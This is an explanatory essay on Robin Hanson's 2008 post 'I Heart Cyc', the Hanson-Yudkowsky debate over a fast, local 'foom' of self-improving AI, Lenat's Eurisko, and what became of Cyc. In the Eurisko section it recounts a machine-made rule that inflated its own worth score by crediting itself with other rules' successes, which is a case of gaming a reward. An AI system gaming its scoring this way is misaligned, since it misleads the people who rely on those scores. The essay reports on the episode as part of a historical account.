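# Robin Hanson's "I Heart CYC": the 2008 defence of Lenat's Cyc project and what became of it

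## What was Cyc, and why did it come up in a debate about superintelligence?

The economist Robin Hanson published the short post "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand in a form a computer can reason with. Hanson argued that if Lenat was right about what holds AI back, a sudden leap to superintelligence through better design becomes less plausible.

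The post was part of a longer argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how machines might surpass people. They traded posts through November and December 2008, often several a week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### Foom, fast and local

Yudkowsky called the event in dispute "foom". On the day Hanson's Cyc post appeared, he explained his claim that AI would at some point go through a fast, local increase in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, rather than the years or decades most people would think of. "Local" meant that the increase would happen inside one system and leave the rest of the world behind. That system would end up far smarter than anything else around, and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

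The driving force is self-improvement. Suppose someone asks a capable AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI runs on such an algorithm. It can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 further neutrons but grows if each leads to 1.0006. He granted that human science also builds on itself, but said that the brain doing the science stays as evolution left it.

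Yudkowsky wrote that most critics object to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson had indeed put most of his effort into that objection. He had opened the series by asking whether anyone would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, and to keep the results to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be such tools. His team showed the public the mouse and working hypertext in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so no single team has them all.

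Hanson did object to "fast", however. On 30 November he wrote that the hardest part to believe was the speed, with an AI doubling its ability in something like an hour. But his reason concerned "local", because growth on that timescale would be over before other teams could react. He did not object to the idea that growth could speed up. He counted up to three episodes in history that had substantially raised the world's rate of economic growth, and noted that farming and industry had spread their gains among competitors much more evenly than some earlier transitions, mainly, he thought, because information had come to leak more easily.

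Cyc came up when Yudkowsky wrote that the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built might still be Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied the following week that Lenat had a theory about why Eurisko led to Cyc, and that anyone who admired Eurisko should take that theory seriously.

### Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the "Automated Mathematician" of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis. AM began with some concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining concepts and judging which results looked interesting. It got as far as the natural numbers and the primes, then stalled. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat wrote that this was because AM couldn't discover new heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up. Eurisko addressed this by treating heuristics as concepts, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics.

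Eurisko stored every concept, whether a weapon or a heuristic, as a record with named slots, one of which held a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. In a war game, for instance, the energy gun started with a worth of 500. Dozens of simulated battles then showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. Ships that carried the gun kept losing, and its worth fell to 100. The worth of heuristics changed in the same way, and the program was more likely to apply those with high scores.

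After a simulated battle, Eurisko compared the two fleets and used their differences to propose several new general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design. It then checked the rules against past battles. If more than one held up, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke another, and simulated battles between them. The best-known rule it found this way was to choose a nearly extreme value for almost everything.

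A rule could score well in Eurisko without being useful. Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, the fullest history of Lenat's work, retells the story of a machine-made rule whose worth score rose almost to the maximum. Lenat found that the rule only added its own name to the discoverers of other rules' successes. Although Eurisko was famous for improving itself, he had to protect a small core of its code from modification by the program.

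The war game was Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the national tournament of July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left against 15 after one exchange of fire, and 46 against 1 after four. The fleet won all six rounds. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with nearly the opposite design, mostly fast ships without armour.

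Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, with the larger share his own, and added that neither could have won alone. The program had run for 1,300 hours of computing time, but every morning Lenat went through the night's results, threw out rules he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He also acknowledged that the discoveries were mostly loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which meant the first hit removed only one person.

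Lenat even thought the program had benefited from its lack of common sense, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. The remark is odd given that he then spent four decades giving a machine common sense, but it fits a game whose rules only loosely resemble the world.

Eurisko did less well in other domains. After about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it had considered a thousand new concepts. Lenat judged 200 of them interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. His 1983 paper still ends confidently, but Liu's history is more pessimistic. According to Liu, Eurisko relied on rules about rules to discover new ones, and these also stopped producing results after a dozen or so uses. Lenat could have added another hundred by hand and got another burst of results, but he would have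 had to keep adding them.

### From running dry to common sense

Lenat thought people don't run out of ideas in the same way because they can borrow from everything else they know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the paper that announced the new project, gives the example of a doctor who is stuck on a case and starts to think of the disease as an enemy army. The doctor can then adapt military tactics to medicine, such as containing the infection or letting it advance a little to learn how it behaves. Such analogies are seldom deep. On this view, their power comes from the breadth of knowledge a person can draw on, and Eurisko had very little knowledge to draw on.

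The same idea was supposed to make the expert systems of the time less brittle. These programs applied a specialist's rules to a narrow field. A program for diagnosing skin disease might well report measles if given a description of a rusty car. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, attributes the fault to a lack of very obvious rules, such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

Lenat thought a machine could not at first pick up such rules by reading, because reading already requires them. A reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are to see that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the pen is in the box". Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that word statistics would not settle such cases, and that learning had the same problem, since it happens "at the fringe of what one already knows". He concluded that people would have to enter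 the first million or so facts by hand. He and Mary Shepherd began doing so in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, though by his own account they had little chance of success.

### How Cyc reasons

The heart of Cyc is a knowledge base, an organised collection of statements in a formal language. Each statement is an assertion. An inference engine, a program that derives new statements from old ones, works on top. Here is a small example adapted from Liu, with the notation slightly simplified:

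```
(isa Socrates MaleHuman)
(genls MaleHuman Human)
(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))
```

The first line places Socrates in the collection of male humans. The second makes every male human a human. The third is a rule that if ?X is human, then ?X is mortal, where ?X can stand for anything.

Suppose someone asks whether Socrates is mortal. No line states this directly, so the engine looks for a rule whose conclusion has the right form. It finds the third line and substitutes Socrates for ?X, so it now has to establish that Socrates is human. That isn't stated directly either, but by the second line he is human if he is a male human, and the first line states that he is. The engine returns "true" along with the chain of steps. A further rule can infer from "mortal" that there is a death, an event with Socrates as its subject, and other assertions can give that event a date, place or cause.

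These steps don't depend on what the words mean to an English reader. If you replaced "Socrates" and "Mortal" with random strings throughout, the engine would still reach the corresponding conclusion. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson depended on this fact.

Common sense is messier than syllogisms, and Cyc handles this in two main ways. The first is the context, or microtheory, which is a set of assertions that share assumptions. "Socrates is alive" is true in a context set in 420 BC but not in one set today. A context can also hold a young child's understanding of physics, or a story with vampires in it, without contradicting the rest of the knowledge base. The second is to treat most assertions as true by default, unless something more specific overrides them, and to weigh the arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's example is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts,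 which may not hold in an operating theatre. His team had first attached a numerical certainty to each assertion, but gave that up because nobody really knew the numbers.

Speed was a harder problem. No inference engine is guaranteed to find every valid conclusion in a language rich enough for everyday thoughts such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", and a general engine is very slow when it has a million assertions to choose from. Lenat's team stopped trying to guarantee every conclusion and wrote specialised engines for common patterns of reasoning. By Liu's account, there were about 20 of these in 1990 and 1,097 in 2007, by which time the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster with the most general engine switched off.

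### The plan, and how far it had got by 2008

Hand entry was only the first stage. Once Cyc held enough knowledge, it was meant to learn by reading and by asking people questions. After catching up with human knowledge, it was meant to learn more by running its own experiments. Lenat compared hand entry to priming a pump: once enough knowledge had been put in, the rest would flow by itself.

The first timetable was more practical. Liu reports that the team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, then some 30,000 more by copying and editing the first ones, and then look for applications. A few years in, Lenat decided that the articles were the wrong target. Machines lacked the knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves out because its readers already have it, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half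 a table is not a table.

By 1995 Lenat could report about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-made assertions after a "person-century" of work. Liu estimates about $100,000 per person-year, which comes to roughly ten million dollars. The last count before Hanson's post is Liu's figure of 1.5 million assertions for 2001. Liu also finds that the total doubled about every six years, and interpolating from that gives somewhat over three million in 2008. Lenat expected Cyc to match a typical person at about 100 million assertions.

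All this labour had produced content, which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha considered the bottleneck in AI. In a 1993 passage that Hanson added to his post, they wrote that researchers can get only so far by tinkering with "empty AIR", their acronym for architecture, implementation and representation. Content is what a system knows, and architecture is its general design, the way it represents knowledge, learns and reasons. In the Socrates example, the three lines are content, and the notation and the matching procedure are architecture. The border is not perfectly sharp. When Cyc failed at a problem, its staff would ask a human expert for the trick, which they might then add as new assertions or as a new engine. But Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction, remarking that in practice one can often tell an AI's algorithms from its content.

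The distinction matters to the argument about Foom because one team, or one machine working on its own code, could in principle find a few deep insights into architecture. A project has to collect three million facts about everyday things like peanut butter and tables one at a time, and other projects can copy or buy those facts once they are written down.

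## What does the post argue, and how did Yudkowsky answer it?

Yudkowsky praised Eurisko and dismissed Cyc in the same sentence of "...Recursion, Magic", his post of 25 November 2008. He also thought Eurisko lacked "insight", his word for abstract knowledge about a whole class of problems, which lets people skip most of the search for a solution. One of his examples was calculus, which makes a wide range of physics problems easier. Lenat also thought Eurisko had stalled for lack of knowledge, so the two men were closer than Yudkowsky's dismissal of Cyc suggests, although Lenat wanted millions of commonplace facts rather than the few powerful abstractions Yudkowsky had in mind.

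Hanson commented that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found "quite plausible", and should at least explain why he thought it wrong. Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his earlier posts. On 29 November Hanson asked a mailing list on artificial general intelligence for the best critiques of Cyc as it then stood, rather than as it was soon after it began. Reed (2008), in *Seeking CYC critiques*, offered to answer questions but warned that his knowledge of Cyc's technology was growing stale. Hanson published "I Heart Cyc" two days later, crediting an email conversation with Stephen Reed.

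### Hanson's argument

The argument in Hanson's post has six steps, and he hedged nearly all of them.

1. Yudkowsky's five posts don't contradict Lenat. Hanson took three points from them: probabilistic networks work much better than messy, ad hoc logics; it is better to be able to generate specific facts from general principles than to be told lots of them; and words depend on hidden machinery in the mind, so that a word without the machinery is like a lever detached from its machine. Hanson wrote that he doubted Lenat's team would disagree with any of this.
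2. AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. People therefore have to enter knowledge by hand until a system can ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson gave this as Lenat's lesson from Eurisko and called it "a reasonable view".
3. Projects should pool their knowledge. Earlier researchers had been too comfortable starting each project from scratch. Hanson endorsed this in the same mild terms.
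4. Cyc's particular choices are open to dispute but not clearly wrong. Critics disliked its logic-like and language-like notation, its use of encyclopedia articles as starting points, its focus on answering over acting, its frequent rebuilding and its secrecy. Hanson thought any project of this size would produce such disputes, and found it "not obvious" that any choice had been a serious mistake. He was less guarded about the result, which in his opinion was a knowledge base of "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration".
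5. Serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge. Other architectures might well work better, but their builders could translate Cyc's assertions into a new format, and no other source came near it. Hanson expected this only if knowing a lot is "anywhere near as important as Lenat thinks". If it is, he asked, how could Cyc be such a waste?
6. If architecture is overrated, a Foom that comes from better architecture is less plausible. Hanson gave this one conditional sentence and no probability.

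The last step doesn't depend on Cyc being any good, since Lenat could have been right that content is the bottleneck and still have chosen a hopeless way to supply it. But the step leaves out Lenat's expectation that a machine would learn faster the more it knew. A machine past his threshold might gather content very quickly, and the argument would then need a further reason why one machine couldn't get far ahead of the rest.

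The first step is the weakest. Lenat might well have agreed with all three points in general, but they still count against Cyc if they apply to it. His team had stopped attaching numerical certainties to assertions and relied on defaults that exceptions could override, which is close to the style of logic Yudkowsky disliked. Whether Cyc's symbols were detached levers was the question in dispute.

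Although he defended Cyc, Hanson wrote that it seemed to hold so small a fraction of common sense that it gave "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI any time soon. Lenat's measure for a typical person was 100 million assertions, and Cyc had about three per cent of that number. Hanson also found it "hard to see" how a system like Cyc could be very dangerous, however much it knew, as long as it only drew conclusions and asked questions.

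### The passage from 1993

Hanson later added a passage that Guha and Lenat wrote in 1993 in reply to reviews of their work. In it, besides making the remark about "empty AIR", they called Cyc an engineering effort to build an artifact and denied that its sole purpose was to test a hypothesis. The artifact was to be a store of information that many programs could use. That fits Hanson's expectation that other projects would import Cyc's knowledge.

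It also makes Cyc hard to use as evidence. Guha and Lenat did state a central assumption, that content is the bottleneck in AI, but a disappointing Cyc wouldn't refute it the way a failed experiment would. Content might matter less than they thought, or they might have built the knowledge base badly.

Guha and Lenat described the code as "just scaffolding" for accumulating content. They wrote new code only when the existing system couldn't handle some assertion or behaviour, and such cases led them to change Cyc's language and architecture. So even on their account, the design had to change to accommodate the content, which is a weaker position than saying that design hardly matters.

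At the end of the post, Hanson linked to a web page that showed random statements from OpenCyc, the public subset of Cyc, "in its best English". MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, reopened the post for discussion on the forum LessWrong four years later. One reader there had found an entry that filed Miss America 2000's victory walk under walking on two legs, and that in turn under "a type of temporally stuff-like thing", and wanted to see some useful output based on this.

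### The renaming test

Yudkowsky answered in the comments, opening with "You heart what?" His main objection was that being able to repeat English statements isn't knowledge. He wrote that this holds for people and a hundred times more for AIs, even if someone turns the words into symbols and arranges them in trees.

He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing every English name in it with a random, meaningless symbol and seeing what it can still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play exactly as before. Its program contains the rules of chess, and those rules determine what each symbol does, so a renamed knight would still move like a knight.

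Here are the three assertions about Socrates after the same treatment:

```
(isa G101 G102)
(genls G102 G103)
(implies (isa ?X G103) (G104 ?X))
```

The words "isa", "genls" and "implies" can stay, because the engine's code defines what they do. If someone now asks whether G104 is true of G101, the engine takes the same steps as before and returns "true".

But these lines could now describe a poodle called Rex just as well as Socrates, given that poodles are dogs and dogs bark. A person who reads "Socrates" and "Mortal" already knows a great deal about Athens and death, and may credit the program with that knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of Cyc was like this. He allowed that it might really understand the word "four", and could perhaps count and check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, though nothing as rich as the standard axioms of arithmetic. He called the rest "fake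 knowledge" and wrote that you can't get knowledge into a computer that way "at all".

Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action. If someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a new random symbol, you could no longer converse, so he argued that the test is a terrible measure of the knowledge conversation depends on. He granted that conversing is a limited ability, and that other ways of acting greatly expand what one can do and know.

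Hanson was right that the names are part of a system's connection to its users. But a person who woke up among strangers speaking an unknown language could still cook a meal, and could learn the new words by watching what people pointed at, whereas Cyc had no way to see. Hanson's reply is also hard to reconcile with his remark on safety. If conversation is action, a system that only draws conclusions and asks questions is still acting on the people who talk to it, so its lack of hands is less reassuring.

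Another commenter defended Cyc with an idea from cryptography. A short coded message may have many possible readings, but beyond a certain length only one makes sense. Likewise, a large body of assertions might have only one sensible reading. Once its nouns and the relation between them are renamed, "The cat is on the mat" could mean that a dog is under a sofa. Other assertions about the shape of the creature's pupils would rule out dogs. "Pupil" is a renamed symbol too, but further assertions can tie it to eyes, and eyes to light. The commenter admitted that finding the one reading that fits might take enormous computing power.

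This is a good answer to a three-line example, and a stronger one for three million lines. It shows that someone who already knew the world might be able to work out from Cyc's structure what the symbols stood for. But Cyc itself had no other knowledge of cats to compare the symbols with.

Even if the test succeeds, it counts only against symbols that people type in. A machine that learned about cats from a camera, or from its own experiments, could hold content that didn't depend on English labels, and its main limitation might still be a lack of content. The objection is therefore serious for Cyc and for Lenat's plan to begin by entering knowledge by hand, but it doesn't settle whether content or architecture is the bottleneck.

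### Missing faculties and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also complained that Cyc lacked a hundred other aspects of thought, such as probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, sensing and acting, and asked how anyone could call it a project for general intelligence. He thought it might make an interesting start-up as a search engine, though he wouldn't invest. As long as Cyc kept its architecture, he would not fear it even with a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon, any more than he would fear a dictionary program with lots of words. Cyc looked so hopeless to him compared with Eurisko that he wondered whether Lenat was secretly doing something else, though he conceded that foolishness was always the simpler explanation.

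Neither man was afraid of Cyc, Hanson because he thought it couldn't act, and Yudkowsky because he thought it contained hardly anything.

Hanson did not directly address the missing faculties. A supporter of Cyc could reply that programmers might add them, so the complaint would apply only to Cyc as it stood in 2008. But if there really are a hundred missing faculties, and each is hard to build, then much of the work of making an AI is designing its architecture.

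Yudkowsky then compared Cyc with chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of our DNA and have brains built on much the same large-scale plan. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up three signs in a row, "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. A chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, so if the sentence doesn't become knowledge in the chimpanzee, it is hard to see why it should in Cyc.

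This argument applies to Lenat's general claim as well as his project. The chimpanzee lacks whatever lets a human child turn a sentence into something it can use, and hearing more facts won't supply that.

Hanson answered that computers already do many things that nobody can train chimpanzees to do, so AI researchers needn't reproduce chimpanzee abilities first. He thought they should be opportunistic and develop whatever weak abilities have the best chance of leading to stronger ones. He wrote "Surely we just don't know, right?" about whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best place to start.

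That is a reasonable view of research strategy, and machines have acquired abilities in a different order from animals. But it doesn't explain what would turn Cyc's sentence about Paris into knowledge. It is also a weaker claim than the post's, since Hanson had found it reasonable to think that people *need* to enter knowledge by hand and now defended doing so as one bet among several.

In the thread that MinibearRex opened in 2012, the reader aaronde raised a related objection, finding it implausible that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. People learn almost everything they know during their own lives, aaronde argued, and a newborn knows less than Cyc, so something else must explain how quickly babies learn. Hanson had addressed this point in 2008. He wrote that since nobody knows exactly how to build a baby, we have to collect what knowledge we can, without knowing which of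 it we will need. This accepts that a baby has something Cyc lacks, and treats hand-entered knowledge as a substitute for it.

### Would machines use Cyc before they could read?

A commenter called Marcello questioned whether Cyc's assertions were knowledge at all. Marcello argued that a string of symbols is knowledge only for a system that can use it to better achieve its goals, just as a dollar bill is money only among people who will trade things for it. For example, people had written hundreds of books on the board game Go that could make a motivated reader a strong amateur. Programmers could read the same books, but no program at the time played at that level. Marcello concluded that the information was the easy part and that the hard part was processing it, which is the job of an architecture.

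Hanson replied that anyone who hopes to build AIs that can read human writing has even more reason to hope for AIs that can use Cyc, because Cyc is more structured and easier to parse. He predicted that machines that could parse and use Cyc "should be feasible well before" machines that could do the same with "random human writings". He did not mind if such machines had to share some basic architectural features with people and with Cyc.

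Another commenter wrote, "I can't take that for granted." A third asked why not, since on the surface Cyc was far more structured than English text. He or she also asked whether the second commenter imagined an AI that would ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

Hanson's reasoning makes sense if parsing is the main obstacle, because Cyc's statements have one grammar and few ambiguities, while an English sentence can have several readings. But Marcello's doubt was about the "use" part of "parse and use". Formal notation makes a statement easier for a program to parse but doesn't specify what to do with it afterward, and a few million formal statements may give the program less to learn from than a library of English text.

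Other commenters also disputed Hanson's claim that serious projects should want to import Cyc. One observed that no significant independent project seemed to have done so, and asked what would convince Hanson that the database had little value if this didn't. Someone replied that no project had got far enough to need it. Another comment gave a different explanation: Google had already collected the whole internet and scanned a large share of all published books, and had shown little interest in Cyc. If that was right, knowledge could matter as much as Lenat thought and Cyc could still be a poor source of it.

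### The argument resumes in 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to Cyc on 29 June 2011, in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, told the Eurisko story again. He said the program had a "nice, elegant architecture" for improving itself but couldn't get far, and he agreed with Lenat that this was because it knew too little.

Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was still trying and that Cyc didn't seem to work even as well as Eurisko. He called this "an iota of evidence" against Lenat's view. Once Lenat had put in lots of knowledge, Yudkowsky said, Cyc "was supposed to go foom, and it totally didn't". Hanson said it had never been clear how much knowledge Cyc would need, and that it apparently didn't have enough. Yudkowsky answered that the theory had "just been incrementally more and more falsified".

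Lenat's own forecasts support Yudkowsky on this point. By 1995 Lenat's team had entered the million facts of the original plan, and Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning. His hopes for both in the next ten years were "very high". Sixteen years later Hanson could still say that Cyc needed more knowledge to reach that point, but raising the threshold each time makes the theory less informative.

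Yudkowsky also argued that showing a mind needs a lot of content isn't enough to make the case against Foom; there must also be "no master trick to learning or producing content". His example of such a trick was science. Chemists and biologists developed their own skills, but both relied on experiment, and their fields grew quickly once people had the method. A machine with a better way of learning might start with almost no content and soon have more than anyone. Hanson replied that, in the economic literature on innovation, most gains come from many small improvements. Locomotives, for instance, got faster and more efficient this way.

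An audience member challenged Hanson's view that gains would spread, objecting that a vast database of connected knowledge leaks less easily than one key idea. Hanson replied that the number of advances matters more than how fast each one leaks. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty of their own, so no one gets far ahead. But if there is a single decisive insight, one team may well be the only one to have it.

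In a post on 3 July, Hanson listed five reasons to think that powerful insights into architecture are rare, including Lenat's experience. But he also wrote that Cyc had much content and "still doesn't learn fast". He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, counts this as at least a partial concession. Hanson's remarks do go further than his 2008 post, in which he found no obviously serious mistake in Cyc's design. The mention of format also partly concedes the importance of architecture, because a format for knowledge is a representation, the R in Guha and Lenat's "empty AIR".

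Hanson kept his claim about content, but now based it less on Cyc and more on systems such as Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, which he credited to the integration of many small contributions. He also gave more weight to hardware, and wrote that most AI successes come when it gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition. He still thought it quite unlikely that one team could find a design good enough to take an AI from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks.

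## What became of Cyc after 2008?

Lenat had been forecasting Cyc's breakthrough for more than twenty years by the time Hanson defended the project. Three of his dated forecasts turned out as follows.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, then applications | The team dropped the articles within a few years, in favour of the knowledge that articles leave out |
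| 1990 | Knowledge pump primed by 1995 | In 1995 Lenat hoped for it within ten years; in 2015 he called the pump 95 per cent primed |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 | About 3 million in 2008 and 30 million in 2022 |

All three forecasts had failed by the time Hanson published his post. The deadline for the last had passed at the end of 2007. Lenat had counted on volunteers to type in facts over the internet, much as they were beginning to write Wikipedia. The only part of the 2001 forecast still open was that by 2011 Cyc would have learned, by reading and talking to people, everything humanity collectively knows. Hanson's remark that Cyc gave "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI any time soon was a better forecast than any of these.

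In the early 1990s Lenat expected Cyc to learn more easily by reading than from its staff once it had about ten million facts. It had one million in 1995, partly because the team had changed Cyc's language around 1990 and had to re-enter its knowledge. By 2015 it had about 15 million, yet Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that people still checked every new assertion by hand. Cyc's continued reliance on hand-checking at that size is more damaging than a missed date, which might only mean that the work went slowly.

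### The public versions close

Lenat had moved the project into his own company, Cycorp, in 1995. In 2002 Cycorp released the first version of OpenCyc, the free subset that Hanson linked to, with 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. The last version, from June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, though most of these only placed one concept under another in a hierarchy. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc around March 2017, explaining that it had diverged from the full system and that people mistook it for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc, a larger version that researchers could use free of charge, ended in 2019 without an announcement. Hanson had expected outside projects to import Cyc, but after 2019 they had no free, current version to import.

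Cycorp's efforts to collect knowledge from the public also petered out. It launched an online game in 2005 in which players judged whether statements were true, and from 2008 a Twitter account posted similar questions for its followers. The account stopped in 2011 after 15,764 posts. Liu found no record of how much knowledge the game gathered. Between 2014 and 2016 Cycorp also took down most of its tutorials and documentation, which Liu attributes to a decision to focus on selling the system.

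That decision became public in March 2016. In *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke to MIT Technology Review of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialist fields such as finance or oncology. A new company, Lucid, was to sell the technology. Under the original plan, a finished Cyc would read for itself and then run experiments. Instead, Lucid's staff interviewed a client's experts, went through the client's documents and entered the results into Cyc.

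Lucid worked with banks on detecting insider trading. In one case Cyc found from an old organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged a possible insider deal. Few people would think to write down the rule that people who sit together usually know each other, and it is the kind of knowledge Lenat had wanted to give machines. But a programmer who only wanted to catch insider traders could have added that rule to an ordinary program in an afternoon.

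### Thirty million assertions

Liu used figures that Lenat and Cycorp had disclosed over the years to estimate totals of about 30 million assertions, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. If the number of assertions keeps doubling every six years, Cyc will reach 100 million in 2032, twenty-five years late.

By Liu's estimate, an assertion cost about five dollars between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. A working knowledge pump should produce a fall like this, because the more knowledge a system contains, the less help it should need to add more. Liu considers that explanation but finds others equally good. Many of the later assertions may have come from commercial projects, and formalising a client's written business rules is easier than working out what everybody knows about fruit and vegetables. Many industries also achieve roughly a sevenfold gain over thirty years through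 practice. The estimates are rough. Dividing the total cost by the total number of assertions gives nearly seven dollars each, more than either rate, so the rates probably leave out some of the spending.

Other figures for Cyc's size and cost are hard to reconcile. Cyc had 24.5 million assertions in 2017 by one count and 15 million in 2015 by Liu's, which would mean it added almost ten million in two years after taking three decades to reach 15 million. Cycorp states on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the decade from the mid-1980s, but press reports in 2002 gave only $60 million for the whole project up to then. Liu's rate per person-year implies about $10 million for the work done by 1995.

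The number of assertions is also a poor measure of Cyc's knowledge. Lenat and Marcus give the example of how Cyc infers that Bullwinkle the Moose isn't Mickey Mouse. Storing a fact like "no moose is a mouse" for every pair of the 10,000 most common types of living things would take on the order of 100 million facts. Cyc's staff instead connected it to the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. Hanson had guessed that Lenat's team would agree with Yudkowsky about generating specific facts from general principles, and he was right about this. But if one rule can replace 100 million facts, it is hard to know how to interpret Lenat's estimate that a typical person knows 100 million assertions.

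People had to find these rules, often by looking at what a writer had left unsaid. If a horse is led into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" were replaced with "roof", "its" would refer to the barn. From this pair of sentences, Cyc's staff would extract the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then try to generalise the first to all animals. They would also add that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life.

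When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer. Hanson expected useful knowledge to accumulate across a large community of builders. Cycorp's experience suggests that this is difficult when every new piece has to fit into one system.

### A thousand specialised reasoners

Guha and Lenat had described Cyc's code as scaffolding for its content. By 2023 the scaffolding included more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules.

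People write assertions in Cyc's formal language, but the system also keeps copies in other forms that suit particular modules. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, a general theorem prover would have to search for a chain of locations leading from the city up to the galaxy, which can take dozens of steps. One Cyc module works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so it can look up the answer in a single step. Other modules are much narrower, such as one that applies the quadratic formula and another that balances chemical equations. At each stage of a problem, the most efficient module that can make progress does so, and the modules then compete again over what is left, until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

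Cyc used its general theorem prover as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admitted that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had gone on for decades. So about ten years before the paper, he wrote, "we quietly turned the general theorem prover off". The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

Lenat and Marcus say the team fell into a trap by assuming that Cyc would need only one way of representing knowledge. This led the team to search without success for a fast, general way of reasoning with that representation. Lenat's team therefore also had to spend a great deal of time on "empty AIR", because a million assertions are of little use if a program takes longer to find the right ones than users will wait.

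This counts against the view that architecture is overrated, but it weakens Hanson's case against Foom less. Many of the modules use a trick that a human expert had explained to Cyc's staff. The modules cooperate by posting partial results where the others can see them, a method that came from an older speech-recognition program. Cyc got faster through a thousand small improvements rather than one deep insight, which is how Hanson thought most progress happens.

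It is harder to say how much of Cyc's output came from common sense. In an online discussion that Liu quotes, people who said they had worked at Cycorp recalled programmers staying up late to hand-code an answer for the next day's demonstration, while Lenat believed that Cyc had worked it out from general principles. Liu treats these accounts as unverified rumours. If they are accurate, even Lenat didn't always know how much his knowledge base contributed.

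### Was it a failure?

Cyc never learned by reading, which Liu attributes to its trouble with English. By about 2000, Cyc could turn its own assertions into stiff but readable English, but translating English into Cyc's language was much harder. In a 2006 test, a system searched for English sentences and translated them into Cyc's language, and human reviewers judged only about half of the results correct. Cycorp never published a score on any public benchmark. In Cycorp's commercial work, Liu found only standard techniques of the kind that IBM or Oracle also sell, and no sign that common sense gave the company an advantage.

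Marcus was kinder in his 2023 obituary of Lenat. He called Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" and described it as a groundbreaking experiment that "never fully gelled". He also thought it got too little credit for still being in business after nearly forty years. He compared it with Babylon Health, a medical AI company once valued at about two billion dollars, which had just gone bankrupt after ten years.

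Cycorp supported itself without debt. At first about half its revenue came from the US government, and later its revenue came from companies. But in 2005 Lenat estimated that perhaps only half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Cycorp's survival shows that customers found the system worth paying for, though they may mostly have been buying the labour of good programmers.

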